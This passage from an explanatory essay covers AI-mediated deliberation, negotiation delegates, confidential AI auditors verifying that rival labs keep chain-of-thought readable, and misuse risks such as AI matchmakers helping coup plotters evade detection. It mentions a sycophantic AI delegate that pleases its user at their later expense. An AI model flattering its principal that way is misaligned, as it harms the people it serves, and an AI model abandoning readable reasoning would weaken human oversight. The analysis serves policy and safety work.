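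More traditional assemblies also use technology. In 2024, Deschutes County in Oregon held one on youth homelessness with support from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication. The organisers sent 12,750 invitations and chose 30 delegates by lottery from those who replied. The delegates spent two weekends learning from local experts, deliberating and voting on recommendations. The virtual assembly in Britain had no experts and no fact-checking, so a council that wanted to rely on AI mediation would have to add both.

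The first public meeting in Washington took place about 26 months after the virtual assembly and nine months after the paper was published. A council that had access to the system and had arranged a trial in advance might have started in mid-2024, about a year sooner.

It is less clear what that year would have been worth. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. If that low expectation is accurate, better group statements will change little until officials commit to responding to them. Before a consultation starts, a council could promise to adopt each widely endorsed proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. This would cost almost nothing and does not depend on better AI.

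### Negotiating on someone's behalf

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had little reason to lie about their opinions, since nothing depended on the result, but rival companies and governments often have one.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a neutral AI that would mediate between AI delegates like those in Vaintrob's sketch. Each side would give it confidential information, and it would search for a deal both would accept. A negotiation over ten issues with five options each has almost 10 million possible packages, far more than people could search.

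The mediator can't count on honest answers. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $60 million for a business and the owner would accept $40 million. If both tell the truth and the mediator splits the difference, the price is $50 million. If the buyer claims a limit of $44 million, the price drops to $42 million. But if the owner's minimum were $46 million, the same lie would prevent a deal worth $14 million to the two of them combined.

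Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can remove every reason to lie without giving up many good deals. A good design can still reduce the benefit of lying, or make it hard to tell when lying would help. The Habermas Machine reduces the benefit a little by using rankings, because someone who exaggerates their dislike of a statement can't rank it lower than last.

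A delegate must also serve its user's real interests. A sycophantic one might bring back a deal that pleases its user today but leaves them much worse off later. Forethought considers this problem unsolved, and thinks the security needed for high-stakes talks isn't possible yet. It suggests starting with minor matters, such as an office's thermostat setting, where a bad deal or a leak would do little harm. It reports no results from such trials.

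### Checking a promise without seeing the secrets

Even a good deal can fail if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping it. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* discusses a case involving AI companies. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can check it for signs of bad intentions. A company might save money by switching to reasoning that people can't read. Everyone might be better off if no company switched, but each company fears that a rival will.

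Two companies could agree not to switch, but neither would let the other inspect its models. Forethought's proposed solution, confidential verification, would work roughly like this:

1. The companies choose an AI auditor together and agree on its questions, such as whether each company's newest model still reasons in readable language.
2. The auditor examines one company's models and records, and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
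3. It reports its answers, and how sure it is that it saw everything and that nobody tried to mislead it.
4. Both companies receive the report, and the auditor's copy of the data is destroyed.

The companies would then swap roles and repeat the process. This could help the two companies in the earlier example by giving each evidence that the other was holding back. In that example, the risk of catastrophe was 12% if both raced and 1% if both held back.

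Several things have to exist before rivals would stake much on such a system.

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it | A possible first step |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The auditor leaks secrets, or someone swaps it for a different program | Test whether two parties can confirm what code a computer in the room is running |
| A model both sides trust | The auditor favours one side or is easy to fool | Build a system that tries to tell real company records from a fake set, and measure how often it succeeds |
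| Legal standing | The losing side ignores the finding | Run an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary one, whose decision still counts |

Forethought thinks current models can already do basic versions of some of this work, such as extracting the terms of a contract, collecting documents and explaining a decision. They can't yet reliably judge conflicting evidence about real-world events, and nobody can show that they are neutral. Forethought is unsure how courts would treat an AI's ruling. A contract that binds both sides to the ruling might be enforceable today, but companies may doubt this until a court has tested such a contract.

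The auditor wouldn't need to catch every violation to deter cheating. If breaking the agreement is worth $100 million to a company and the penalty is $400 million, cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. False alarms are harder to tolerate than missed violations. With an audit every three months and a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, an honest company would have a 46% chance of being wrongly accused at least once within three years. After that, it might see little point in staying honest. The auditor will therefore probably be used first where a person can review a disputed finding, for example to check that a company withheld only privileged documents from a court case.

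*Coercive Cooperation* argues, more ambitiously, that very advanced AI could let rival powers build overwhelming defences and verify that the weapons are useful only for defence. This depends on AI far more capable than today's and on both sides accepting the verification before they have the defences.

Companies will pay for ordinary negotiation assistants, so outside funding would probably bring those forward by no more than three months. It could bring confidential verification forward by much more. If secure hardware, trusted auditors and court tests take two years to arrange, and nobody starts until the models are good enough, rivals will have capable models for two years before they can use them. Starting now could save one to two years, though this estimate is a guess because nobody has yet taken such a system through all these steps.

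### Helping the wrong people to cooperate

A tool that helps two companies keep a safety agreement can also help them fix prices. Forethought accepts that coordination tools could help cartels, criminals and people planning a coup, and that confidential tools are the most dangerous.

Anyone a plotter approaches might report the plot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a coup needs 20 officers and each has a 5% chance of reporting it when approached. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If an AI matchmaker searched private messages for sympathisers and cut each officer's chance to 1%, the overall chance would fall to 18%. Forethought sketches a similar matchmaker for benign purposes but sees no easy way to design it, because governments can use the data for surveillance if many people can see it, and criminals can use the tool to find each other if nobody can.

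Verification could also strengthen threats. A government might set up a system to cut off a neighbour's electricity unless the neighbour gives up some territory, and make it impossible to call off. The neighbour would normally suspect a bluff, but a confidential auditor could confirm that the threat was real without revealing how to disable the system.

Binding agreements can also come too early. Forethought suggests that negotiations over the world after superintelligence might divide up resources beyond the solar system long before anyone understands what those resources are worth. AI delegates could settle such a deal in days, and automatic enforcement could make it very hard to undo. Expiry dates and a right to renegotiate would reduce this danger, but they would also make commitments less reliable.

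Forethought still favours speeding up some of these tools. As with misinformation trackers, it expects someone to build them anyway, and it thinks society may need them to get through the development of advanced AI safely. It also observes that small cliques with clear interests already work together more easily than large groups do. If so, coordination tools might help the public more than they help cartels. That is plausible for public discussion tools, but secret tools remove cliques' biggest obstacle, the fear of betrayal.

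For this reason, Forethought wants "defense-favoured" designs and regards generic acceleration as risky. It sees little potential for misuse in open facilitation, such as the Habermas Machine, or in widely available software that checks an organisation's rules for loopholes. If only a few people had that software, they could exploit the loopholes they found.

Another defensive design would let oversight bodies use AI to compare an institution's public claims with its internal records, without publishing the records. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of a faulty computer system. A tool that detected the mismatch between the Post Office's claims and its records early might have spared many of them.

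A sensible rule for agreements between rivals would be to keep the evidence secret and the terms public. Two AI companies could then prove that they were honouring a safety agreement without revealing their models, and regulators could check that the agreement didn't also fix prices. Conspirators couldn't use such a service without publishing their plans. The rule won't stop anyone from building a service that keeps the terms secret too, but funders can refuse to pay for one.

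Funding matters because the market will favour business uses. Forethought expects businesses to adopt negotiation and arbitration tools readily, but expects slower adoption in diplomacy and decisions involving whole societies. If the tools use a lot of compute, wealthy organisations will benefit first. Public oversight tools are a good place for a charity to start because developers can test them without permission on old cases whose internal documents are now public. One example is the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.
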